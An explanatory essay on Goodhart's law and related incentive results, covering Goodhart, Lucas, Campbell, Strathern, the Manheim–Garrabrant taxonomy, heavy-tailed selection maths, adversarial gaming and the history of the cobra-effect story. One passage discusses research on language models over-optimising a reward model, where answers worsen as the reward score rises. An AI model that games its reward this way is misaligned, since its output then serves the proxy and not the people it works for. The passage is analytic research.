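# Why public measures get gamed: Goodhart's law and related incentive results

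## What Goodhart's law says and where it came from

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control an outcome. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 while discussing monetary policy. Most people now know it in a broader form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and they apply it to schools, hospitals and police forces. Other writers made similar claims at about the same time, and these are often called Goodhart's law too.

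Suppose a city tests every pupil once a year and calculates an average score for each school. The city cares about how much the children learn, which is its *goal*, written G. It cannot observe learning directly, so it uses the score as its *measure* (or proxy), written M. For some years officials only file the scores. Then the city publishes them in a ranked table, pays bonuses to the schools at the top and closes some at the bottom, and parents start to use the table to choose schools. The score has become a *target*, meaning that rewards, penalties or choices now depend on it.

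The city is the *regulator* here, which in this literature means anyone who chooses a measure and acts on it, with or without legal powers. Each school is an *agent*, a person or organisation that responds to the measure and has its own goals, such as staying open.

A school can raise its test scores by teaching better, so that pupils learn more. This is *improvement*. It can also drill pupils on the questions likely to come up, or encourage the weakest to stay at home on test day. Scores then rise without a matching rise in learning, which is *gaming*. Published scores look the same in both cases, but one way to check is to give pupils another test with little at stake. According to ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, the gains that some American states have reported on high-stakes tests do not appear to carry over to lower-stakes ones.

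The table is also a *public mirror*, meaning a published description of people or organisations that is based on data they can influence and that others act on. An inspector's private notes on the same schools would not be a public mirror, even if they were just as accurate, because parents would not use them to choose a school and head teachers would not know what was in them.

### Goodhart and the money supply

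In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to reduce inflation but could not control it directly. They settled on the money supply as a quantity that moved with inflation and that they might be able to manage. There are several ways to count money, depending on which deposits are included with notes and coins, and each count is called a monetary aggregate. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relation to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation.

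By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. Goodhart grants that an oil shock, a jump in inflation and a property boom and bust would have strained any forecast for 1973 and 1974. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the monetary aggregate each country had chosen as its target. He repeats a line attributed to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

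The comparison between aggregates is interesting because the oil shock hit the whole economy, while only one aggregate was the target. It is still weak evidence, because the banks had picked the aggregate with the best record. The best record in any group usually owes something to luck, so that aggregate was likely to do somewhat worse afterwards even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity people have noticed "will tend to collapse" when someone leans on it to control an outcome. He has described this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him as saying that he is better known for that line than for what may be hundreds of more serious academic articles.

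The sentence does not explain the collapse. One explanation, which McIntyre (2000) cites from a popular reference book, is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If the central bank restricts one kind of deposit, banks and their customers can move to a close substitute that falls outside the official count, which makes the count a poorer guide to spending. Goodhart later added that authorities who have announced a target want to show that they have met it. They may therefore change their own conduct, or ignore it when they notice the institutions they regulate manipulating the outcome.

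### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas supplied the analysis that Goodhart's remark lacked, though for a somewhat different claim. His target in 1976 was the practice of fitting a model of the economy to past data and then running it forward under various policies to see which came out best. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote such a model as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

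where y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside influences, ε for random shocks, and θ for a set of numbers that the economist estimates from the past. Running the model under a new policy makes sense only if θ stays put when x changes. But θ summarises how households and firms make decisions, and they decide partly by what they expect to happen. A new policy changes what it is sensible to expect. Their decisions change with it, and so does θ.

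One of his examples concerns the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A supplier who sees the price of his own good go up cannot tell at once whether his good has become more valuable or whether all prices are rising. He allows for some of each and produces a little more. Output therefore rises above its normal level y* when inflation is higher than suppliers had expected:

y = y* + b(Δp − π).

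Here Δp is actual inflation, π is the average rate that suppliers expect, and b is a positive number. As long as π holds steady, a plot of output against inflation will show a dependable upward line, and a government may conclude that it can raise output by allowing more inflation. Suppose it raises average inflation from 2 to 6 per cent. Once suppliers understand the new policy, they expect 6 per cent, so the average surprise is zero again and output returns to y*. The slope b can also change. If policy makes the general price level more erratic, suppliers will attribute more of any price rise to general inflation and respond to it less.

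The suppliers in this story aren't gaming anything, since they have no interest in the economist's chart and may not know that it exists. Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasts and denied only that they could compare policies. He also argued, in some tension with worries about publicity, that people's responses become predictable when the government follows a rule that it has announced and that they understand. Policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will react therefore have to be open with them about the policy.

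### Campbell on corrupted indicators

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, came to the subject from the evaluation of social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) proposed what he called "pessimistic laws": the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it become, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it was meant to track.

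He counted these as two laws, and police statistics show why. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could improve the rate, and make it less accurate, by not recording a complaint or by waiting to record it until the case was solved. Campbell also cites the researcher Jerome Skolnick's finding that burglars caught in the act could plea-bargain for a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of them were confessing to crimes they had not committed. This practice damaged the administration of justice as well as the statistics.

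Campbell thought schools offered a very clear example. In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions that would be on the final test. When this came out, they replied that they had met the agreed goal, which was to raise scores on that one test. Most people thought it a scandal. But when Campbell wrote, people still disagreed about whether it was acceptable to coach pupils on similar questions from other tests, which suggests that it can be hard to distinguish improvement from gaming. He thought achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that they lose this value when the scores become the goal.

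Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and claimed only that his laws held "at least for the U.S. scene". In Chicago, he noted, elaborate precautions protected the vote count and few protected the census, yet people distrusted the vote and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on votes, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. Two sets of figures from one city are weak evidence, and the precautions may have been a response to earlier fraud. Still, the comparison suggests that the trouble comes more from what depends on a number than from how poorly it is guarded. Campbell also allowed for exceptions, such as the cost-of-living index, which seemed to him relatively immune even though it was used in public decisions. He wanted researchers to find out why.

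### The popular wording

The version most people quote came two decades later from scholars writing about audit and accountability. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, restated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was studying the spread of performance audits through British universities, took the idea from Hoskin and gave it its familiar form in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

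Her example was the 2.1, the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less the grade distinguishes between them. This happens even without cheating, because if nearly all students get a 2.1, the grade no longer separates them, whether they worked harder or the examiners marked more gently.

Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that the slogan dropped the useful part of Goodhart's remark. Goodhart was talking about a statistical regularity, a link between something a central bank could count and something else it cared about. Replacing "regularity" with "measure" makes the claim false in plain cases. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is a good measure of progress against smallpox, however hard a health ministry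 tries to reduce it. Central banks have mostly dropped intermediate targets and aim at inflation itself.

These examples count against the slogan taken literally, but less against Campbell. If a district officer's promotion depended on reporting few infections, he might leave cases out, much as the police left out complaints, and the count would be wrong even though it measured the right thing. Davies accepts that targeting what one actually cares about does not guarantee success, because gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart described.

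### Who said it first, and what exactly they said

Campbell probably has a better claim to priority than Goodhart. According to a note on the first page of his 1976 paper, he presented a version of it in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, the year before the Sydney conference. Jeff Rodamar has argued that Campbell came first because formulations of the law go back to 1969, and Manheim (2018) agrees with him in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. Jerome Ravetz also has a claim. His 1971 book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* discussed how skilled people pursue their own ends at the expense of a task when its goals are subtle, though he did not state a law about measures. Lucas claimed no priority, writing that almost everything in his essay was already implicit in the work of earlier economists, as far back as Frank Knight in 1921.

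The dispute matters less because these authors did not all discover the same thing. A classroom example from Manheim helps to separate their ideas. Students who sit near the front tend to get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the link between seat and grade will probably disappear, even though no student has tried to change it. If the teacher instead announces that part of the grade will depend on where a student sits, students have a reason to compete for the front row, and grades become a poorer guide to what students have learned. Manheim connects the first case with Goodhart and the second with Campbell.

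Campbell's law applies only when agents respond to the indicator itself because something they want depends on it. Lucas's argument also assumes that agents respond, but they respond to the policy and need not know that anyone is measuring them. Goodhart's original sentence leaves open what makes the regularity collapse, so it doesn't require agents to respond. (His later account describes the core of the Lucas critique as people adjusting their behaviour to meet the target, which is closer to Campbell than to Lucas.) The popular wording is even looser and gives no cause. So when a relationship fails under a new policy, as the monetary ones did in the 1970s, the failure is not by itself evidence that anyone gamed it.

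### The definition of a Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant tried to replace these sayings with something more exact. They note that none of the earlier authors had defined their terms formally, so the paper's categories do not match what those authors discussed. They start from a system that can be in various states s. The goal gives each state a value G(s), which the regulator does not know well enough to act on, so the regulator acts on a measure M(s) instead. In the simplest case, the regulator allows only states in which M(s) reaches some threshold c, as a city might keep open only the schools that score at least c. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimising the measure causes the statistical relationship between the measure and the goal to collapse.

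They distinguish four kinds. In a regressional effect, selecting for a high score on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error, so some of the top schools merely had a lucky year. In an extremal effect, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when scores climb so high that further gains no longer reflect more learning. In a causal effect, the regulator's action breaks the relationship, for instance when the city pays for lessons in test technique. In an adversarial effect, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's breaks the relationship, as the contractors did in Texarkana. This last kind is the closest to Campbell's law.

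## How a measure fails when nobody games it

A measure can mislead its user even if every agent behaves honestly or no agents are involved. Three of the four effects that Manheim and Garrabrant list (regressional, extremal and causal) are of this kind.

### Error in the measure

Take the city that ranks its schools by test score, and write each school's score as

M = G + e,

where G is how much the pupils have learned and e is error, such as luck in which questions came up or illness on the day. Put everything on a scale where the average school is at 0. Suppose that G and e are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. M then has a variance of 2.

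One school scores 3. Since learning and error have the same distribution, the score gives the city no reason to think that one contributed more than the other. On average each contributes half, so the expected goal is 1.5. For normal distributions in general,

expected G, given a reading of m = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)).

If the error variance were only 0.25, the same score of 3 would imply an expected goal value of 2.4. Individual schools also vary around the expected value. In the equal-variance case, fewer than 2 in 100 of the schools that score 3 have a goal value of 3 or more.

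Selecting schools by score still helps. A school that scores 3 has expected learning of 1.5 and a school that scores 2 has expected learning of 1, so the city does best to pick the higher score. If it kept only the top 1 per cent of schools by score, their scores would average about 3.8 and their learning about 1.9. If it could see learning directly and selected on that, the top 1 per cent would average about 2.7. Selecting on the noisy score therefore achieves about 70 per cent of the gain that selecting on learning would. But if the city took the scores at face value, it would think the selected schools were twice as good as they are.

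Garrabrant, in his earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls this regressional effect by far the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the measure and the goal are not identical. In his example, height helps in basketball, but a randomly chosen seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse than the best player, whose height he gives as 6 feet 3 inches.

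The same effect occurs in decision analysis. When an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate, that project tends to be worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when each estimate, taken alone, is unbiased. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest illustration, in which three projects are all truly worth zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen project falls short of its estimate by that much on average. With ten such projects, the average shortfall would be about 1.5.

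Pulling each estimate back towards what one would have expected beforehand, as the formula above does, removes the disappointment. The ranking stays the same if all the readings are equally noisy, but can change otherwise. Suppose a small school scores 3 with an error variance of 3, because a few pupils can swing its average, and a large school scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected goals are 0.75 and 1.6, so the city should prefer the large school. Small schools also tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of a table of raw scores, because their averages are noisier.

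### How often large errors occur

In the example so far, each extra point of score brings half a point of learning, however high the scores go. That depends on the shape of the distributions, especially their tails, meaning how quickly values become less likely as they get larger.

Normal tails shrink so quickly that fewer than one in a hundred of the errors above four standard deviations exceed five. A very high score therefore most likely comes from a school that is both fairly good and fairly lucky, because a great deal of either would be much rarer. Kwa and Thomas explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that with heavy tails, where very large values are less rare, a very high reading is instead likely to be almost all goal or almost all error. If both have the same heavy-tailed distribution, these two outcomes are equally likely. The expected goal is still half the reading, but hardly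 any individual case is near that average. If the error has the heavier tail, the top readings are nearly all error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how this affects the correlation between M and G among the top readings. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together. Their results are easiest to follow when G lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the city keeps schools whose score is above some high bar m. A school with goal g clears the bar only if its error is larger than m − g, so a worse school needs a larger error. The correlation then depends on how far an error that is large enough to clear the bar tends to overshoot it.

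With an exponential distribution, the schools that clear the bar exceed it by the same average amount wherever it is set. Good and bad schools that clear it therefore have the same average score, and the correlation between quality and score among them is zero. As the bar rises, the expected value of the goal increases for a while and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, because further selection on the measure is useless but does no harm.

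A power law behaves differently. Its density falls in proportion to 1/x^β, where β is a fixed number, and its average overshoot grows with the height of the bar. The average score of the schools that get through is

m + (m − g)/(β − 2),

which is lower for better schools. Take β = 3.5 and a bar of 10. The worst schools that get through average 16.7 and the best average 16. The correlation has become negative, because the schools that needed the most luck overshot by the most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart. In their calculations the expected goal first rises as selection tightens, then falls sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection.

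With normal errors, the overshoot shrinks as the bar rises, so better schools keep a small advantage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that when the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top readings approaches zero, but extremely slowly. In the equal-variance example, it is 0.71 across all schools and about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent.

If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether the goal or the error has the thicker tail. When the goal does, the correlation between measure and goal among the top readings approaches 1, because the extraordinary readings come from extraordinary schools. When the error does, the correlation turns negative, though this may require extreme selection. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated, the correlation turned negative only at around the top one in four million.

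*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved related results for the goal itself. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the goal's average among cases above the bar returns to its ordinary average as the bar rises. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's average above the bar rises without limit. As long as the error is independent, selecting on M never does worse on average than picking at random. So when El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe hard selection as harmful, they are comparing it with milder selection, not with ignoring the measure.

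A regulator therefore cannot tell from a high correlation alone how selective it can safely be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for thick-tailed errors. With an overall correlation of 0.9, a regulator should take no less than the top 49 per cent, and with 0.99 no less than the top 14 per cent. To select the top 1 per cent safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. But with normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their approximation puts the danger point near the top one in 50 billion. The rule for thick-tailed errors can also be too strict. In the power-law example above, it would have ruled out going beyond the top one in 256, although the trouble began only at much more selective cutoffs.

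The heavy-tailed results matter more for measures with no maximum, such as citation counts and company profits, where a few values can be enormous. An average exam mark has a maximum, so its error can't follow a power law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the tail results to argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can locate in advance the point at which a measure will fail.

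### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption. For example, a test may be less accurate for weak pupils than for strong ones, so the size of its error depends on the ability it is supposed to measure.

Kwa and colleagues give a simple case in which this undoes the good news about light tails. Learning is normal with a variance of 1. Schools more than one point from the average get exactly the score they deserve. Schools within one point of the average get a score with a normal error of variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of learning, so the test favours nobody. But a score of 5 almost always belongs to a middling school with a big error, because truly exceptional schools are so rare. The expected goal at a score of 5 is about 0.3, while at a score of 1.5 it is about 0.9. (Kwa and colleagues say that the expected goal tends to 0 as the bar rises.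 On these numbers it tends to 1, the top of the noisy band, but either way it stops far short of what independence would allow.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption more systematically. They also redefined the labels to describe what happens to the goal as selection tightens. Goodhart's law is *benign* if the correlation between measure and goal fades to zero among top readings but the expected goal still approaches its maximum. It is *weak* if the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and *strong* if the expected goal approaches its minimum. Under these definitions, the normal case, which the 2024 paper treated as a very weak Goodhart effect, is benign. A bounded goal with power-law errors, which the 2024 paper called strong, is only weak, because the expected goal returns to its average and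 falls no lower.

For a normal goal and a normal error that may be correlated, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that selecting readings above a high threshold m gives an expected goal of about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. With a = 4 and b = 1, each point of the threshold is worth 0.8 of a point of the goal when c is 0, about 0.71 when c is 1, and a full point when c is −1. A negative covariance helps because good schools then tend to have unlucky errors, and a good school that scores highly has done so in spite of this. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence leaves the normal case benign, provided the goal varies more than the error. That condition is important. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, and the schools with the highest scores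 are worse than average.

Their heavy-tailed example is a case of strong Goodhart. The goal is never below 0 and averages 1, and the error tends to be large when the goal is small. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now describes the error's tail, which is thinner when b is larger. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. Selecting with a high threshold is therefore worse than picking at random, which could not happen if the error were independent of the goal.

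The example also reverses the earlier lesson about tails, since a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster. When large errors are rarer, the goal must be even smaller to produce an error of a given size. This is one constructed case, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a similar case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but the expected goal still falls without limit.

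Machine learning provides some indirect evidence that dependence matters in practice. Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second program that predicts how people would rate each answer. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that pushing this score too far makes the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of open reward models, using tens of thousands of samples, and found mostly light ones. If the errors were both light-tailed and independent, their theorems would not predict the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality. But they could observe only the scores, not the errors, and they did not test the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

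A reviewer of the essay by Kwa and Thomas thought independence was implausible for a more basic reason. People choose a measure because it works in ordinary conditions, but in other conditions it may have little to do with the goal. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dolls than humans. This failure is closer to the extremal effect than to random noise.

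### Readings outside the familiar range

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of the extremal effect.

One kind of failure is called *model insufficiency*. A regulator learns a simplified relation that is nearly right over the range it has seen, then uses it to select among cases outside that range. Suppose that learning depends on daily hours of homework h as G = h − 0.2h², and that every school the city has studied sets half an hour or less. Over that range the squared term is never more than 0.05, which ordinary noise would hide, so the city adopts the simpler rule that learning equals h. It then uses the rule to choose among schools whose homework hours vary far more. The rule rates a school that sets five hours at 5, although its true value is 0. The best school sets two and a half hours and has a true value of 1.25. The relation between homework and learning did not change,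 but the city's rule approximates it well only when h is small.

In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, an algorithm recommended items to a user whose tastes drifted towards whatever it had already shown them. The measure came from a model of the user that gave their underlying taste ten times the weight it should have had. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal, while another setting would have reached 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this as compelling evidence that the same thing happens in practice, but it shows that the setting with the best score on a measure can do badly on the goal even when the two have a correlation of 0.8.

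The other form is a *change of regime*. The regulator may have learned the relation perfectly for ordinary cases, but the relation changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. An engineer can predict storm damage well from readings below that limit, but above it the same reading may go with much stronger winds and much more damage. The boundary can also be a natural one. Wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. More data from ordinary cases would improve a poor approximation like the city's homework rule, but the engineer could not learn what happens above the boundary layer from more data collected near the ground.

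Garrabrant returns to basketball for a human example. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Extreme height usually has an unusual cause, and in his case the cause also made it hard to play basketball.

Limits on what is possible can have a similar effect. Garrabrant imagines two positively correlated quantities whose values must fall within a large circle. If the circle has a radius of 5, a point with M = 4 can have a G as high as 3, but the point with M = 5 has a G of exactly 0. Someone who searches a small sample for the highest M will usually find a good G as well. As the sample grows, both improve at first. Once the sample is large enough for the search to reach the edge of the circle, the shape of the edge determines the result instead of the correlation. A regulator that had tested the measure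 only on small samples would not have seen this problem.

### When the regulator's own action breaks the link

In the cases so far, the regulator chose among things that already existed. It can also intervene, changing something to try to raise the goal. Garrabrant's test for the causal effect is that it disappears if the regulator only picks cases that already have a high reading, instead of acting to produce one. For example, picking good basketball players out of a crowd will tend to select tall people, but taking up basketball won't make someone taller.

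*Intervening on a shared cause* is the first of the three forms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Let X be pupils' reading ability, which helps them to learn history (G) and also helps them to understand the questions in the history exam (M):

G = X + u and M = X + v.

X has a variance of 4, and u and v are independent errors with a variance of 1 each. G and M then each have a variance of 5. They share only X, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. If the city teaches every pupil to read equally well, X no longer varies, only the errors differ between pupils, and the correlation falls to 0. If the city only narrows the gaps in reading, so that the variance of X falls from 4 to 1, the correlation falls to 0.5.

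If everyone now reads as well as the best readers used to, pupils will have learned more history and scored higher on the exam. But a higher score no longer indicates that one pupil has learned more history than another, and if the city keeps selecting by score, it will be selecting for luck. A measure can therefore stop working because of a real improvement. In Manheim and Garrabrant's own example, students take two tests. If a teacher trains them in general test-taking skills, their scores on one test will probably become a poorer guide to their scores on the other.

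The regulator can also *intervene on an intermediary*, something on the causal path from the goal to the measure. In a simple fuel gauge, the fuel in the tank lifts a float and the float moves a needle. A mechanic who props up the float gets a high reading without adding fuel, and the needle no longer depends on how much is in the tank.

In *metric manipulation* the regulator sets the measure directly. For example, a city might raise every school mark below 50 to 50. The marks above 50 are as informative as before, but a mark of 50 no longer shows whether a school nearly passed or failed badly. Manheim and Garrabrant count such a change as causal only if the regulator makes it. If a teacher changes the marks to look good, the case is adversarial.

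A wrong belief about causes can produce a regressional effect instead of a causal one. Suppose the city thinks that scores depend only on learning, when they also depend on whether pupils have eaten breakfast. If the city only uses scores to select schools, breakfast is one more source of error, which makes the regressional effect larger. If it buys everyone breakfast because schools with well-fed pupils have higher scores, it has intervened, and this can produce a causal effect in which scores rise with no matching rise in learning.

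A causal effect doesn't require a wrong belief either. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator that decides where to build windmills using a model that accurately describes wind speeds before construction. If it builds many windmills in the same place, they slow the wind, and the model is no longer accurate there.

### Whether the regressional effect is Goodhart's law

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional effect does not belong on the list. If the effect means only that a person who cannot measure something perfectly will not optimise it perfectly, everyone already knew that. It also doesn't fit the usual wordings of the law. Suppose that seven-foot players are on average better than players of 6 feet 3, and that none of the other effects applies. A coach who selects for height is using an imperfect measure, but it was just as imperfect before the coach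 used it, so it has not "ceased to be a good measure", and the statistical regularity has not collapsed. The paper argues for keeping the name "Goodhart's law" for failures that go beyond the error one should have expected from the start.

For normal errors this is largely right. In the worked example, a point of score implied half a point of learning both before and after the city selected schools. The correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.30 among the selected schools, but correlations usually fall when the same data are restricted to a narrower range. The critic mentions this effect and doubts that it is what Garrabrant meant. Garrabrant regards the adversarial effect as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark.

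Heavy-tailed errors are harder for the critic to dismiss, because beyond a certain point a higher reading means a lower expected value for the goal. The critic could answer that this was true before anyone selected on the measure, and that selection only made it matter. But the same answer would rule out much of the extremal effect, which the critic accepts. For example, the wind instrument already read low in storms before anybody relied on it.

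The regressional effect, whatever one calls it, also matters in practice. Manheim and Garrabrant describe it as always present and note that agents with other goals can make it worse. Showing that agents have gamed a measure therefore requires knowing how misleading the measure would have been without them.

Suppose the city rewards the schools that scored 3 and then gives their pupils a second, equally noisy test with nothing at stake. If every school has been honest, the second scores will average 1.5. This fall is not evidence of cheating, though a newspaper that saw the scores drop by half might well accuse the schools of it. If the second scores averaged 0.5 instead, gaming could explain the further one-point fall, but so could the extremal and causal effects. The city can calculate the 1.5 only if it knows how noisy its test is. The best time to measure the noise is before anything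 depends on the scores, by testing the same pupils twice.

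## How people who know the measure defeat it

The adversarial effect requires an agent who knows which measure the regulator uses and has a different goal from the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two groups by the source of the agent's motive. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent already has a goal, can foresee how the regulator will choose, and acts first to turn that choice in their favour. In a *cobra effect*, the regulator creates the motive, usually by rewarding a high score, and the agent earns the reward in a way the regulator did not intend.

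*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) gives an example of misalignment from electricity markets. Some grids use a program that sets output and prices by known criteria. A company that owns power plants or lines can work out how the program will react to a closure, and schedule its maintenance so that prices move in its favour. Manheim says that Enron did this, legally. Enron only had to know the program's criteria, and nobody had offered it a reward for closing a plant on a particular day.

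### An agent that chooses first

Manheim and Garrabrant describe misalignment with a small model:

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X.

The regulator's measure is its goal plus an error. The agent sees that measure and then picks its own, which is the agent's goal multiplied by the same error.

Suppose the city wants to buy one teaching programme, and a publisher decides which programmes to submit. The city tries out whatever it receives and buys the one with the highest test score. G_R is how much pupils learn, and X is the number of points by which the score overstates that learning. A programme that drills pupils on likely questions has a positive X, and one that spends time on material outside the test has a negative X. G_A is the publisher's profit. Programmes that teach less are cheaper to produce, so the publisher's profit on them is higher. The publisher uses M_A to decide what to submit.

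| Programme | Learning (G_R) | Error (X) | Test score (M_R) | Profit (G_A) | Publisher's measure (M_A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 11 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | 8 | −3 | 5 | −1 | 3 |

If the city could try all four, it would buy programme 2, and pupils would learn 8. The publisher instead submits the two programmes with the highest M_A, which are 1 and 4. The city compares scores of 7 and 5 and buys programme 1. Pupils learn half as much, and the publisher makes a profit of 1 instead of a loss of 1. Every score the city sees is genuine, and the city follows its own rule.

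The publisher submits programme 4, on which it would lose money, but the city is unlikely to buy it because the programme's error makes it look worse than it is. With only four programmes, the publisher could have submitted programme 1 alone. Multiplying profit by error is more useful when an agent has to offer a range, because it selects profitable options that will look better than they are and unprofitable ones that will look worse.

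Across all four programmes, M_A has no correlation with profit, so someone who knew only the publisher's measure would see no sign that it served the publisher. M_A and profit become connected when the city selects among the programmes. If the city considers only scores of 7 or more, programmes 1 and 2 remain, and the profitable one has the higher M_A. Manheim later described the agent's choice of measure as "purely parasitic", since it is no use to the agent without the regulator's selection.

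Manheim and Garrabrant say that the correlation before selection is zero whenever X is normally distributed. In fact X must also have a mean of zero. If X is independent of G_A, then

Cov(G_A, M_A) = E[X] · Var(G_A),

where E[X] is the mean of X. Suppose the test flatters every programme by 4 more points, so that X is 7 or 1. The four values of M_A become 7, −7, 1 and −1, and their correlation with profit is 0.8. The mistake does little harm to the argument. Adding 4 to every score leaves the city's ranking unchanged, and the publisher, which now submits programmes 1 and 3, still sells programme 1. But its measure no longer looks unrelated to its profit.

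The paper calls this model Campbell's law, but the name fits loosely. The contractors in Campbell's Texarkana example earned money for each pupil's gain, so the people who hired them supplied the motive. By the paper's own division, that makes the case a cobra effect. The division is sometimes hard to apply. A head teacher might drill pupils because the city closes low-scoring schools or because it pays bonuses. Only the bonuses give the school a new goal, since its staff already want it to stay open.

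### Cobras and rats

The cobra effect takes its name from a story about colonial Delhi. The British offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. When officials discovered this and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, which left more cobras than before.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the story of cobra breeding in Delhi "supposed", and their caution is justified. British officials in India did pay for dead snakes. According to Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, the Madras Presidency recorded 74 snakes killed in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873, then halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. That year the *Morning Advertiser* reported an allegation that people were breeding cobras for the money, but added that they could catch a seemingly unlimited number on uncultivated land. In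 1877 the Bombay government argued that a higher reward would encourage breeding, but cited no cases. The society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, and the allegations it quotes concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal, not Delhi. It rescues snakes and wants economists to drop the term "cobra effect", so it is not neutral, but it names its documents. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) also finds little historical evidence for the Delhi story.

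In 1887 the Bombay government asked the local natural history society whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. The society printed the answer in its journal as *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward*. Its honorary secretary, H. M. Phipson, thought breeding "highly improbable", since as far as he knew cobras had never bred in captivity. He suspected the rumour began because people collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, in case the young were venomous and would earn the reward. Phipson thought officials should encourage this. The eggs came from wild snakes, so each reward still paid for the removal of a snake.

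Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the India Office, argued in 1891 that breeding venomous snakes would never pay because they take so long to grow. But Phipson thought that people might sometimes keep pregnant vipers and claim the reward on the newborn young, in which case slow growth would not matter much. Phipson was also giving an expert opinion, not reporting on an inspection of villages, so some breeding may have gone on without leaving a record. The rumour was still alive in 1907, when an MP told the Secretary of State for India that rewards encouraged snake charmers to breed venomous snakes (Hansard, 1907). The minister neither confirmed nor denied it, and replied that the rewards usually cost no more than £200 a year in the whole of India.

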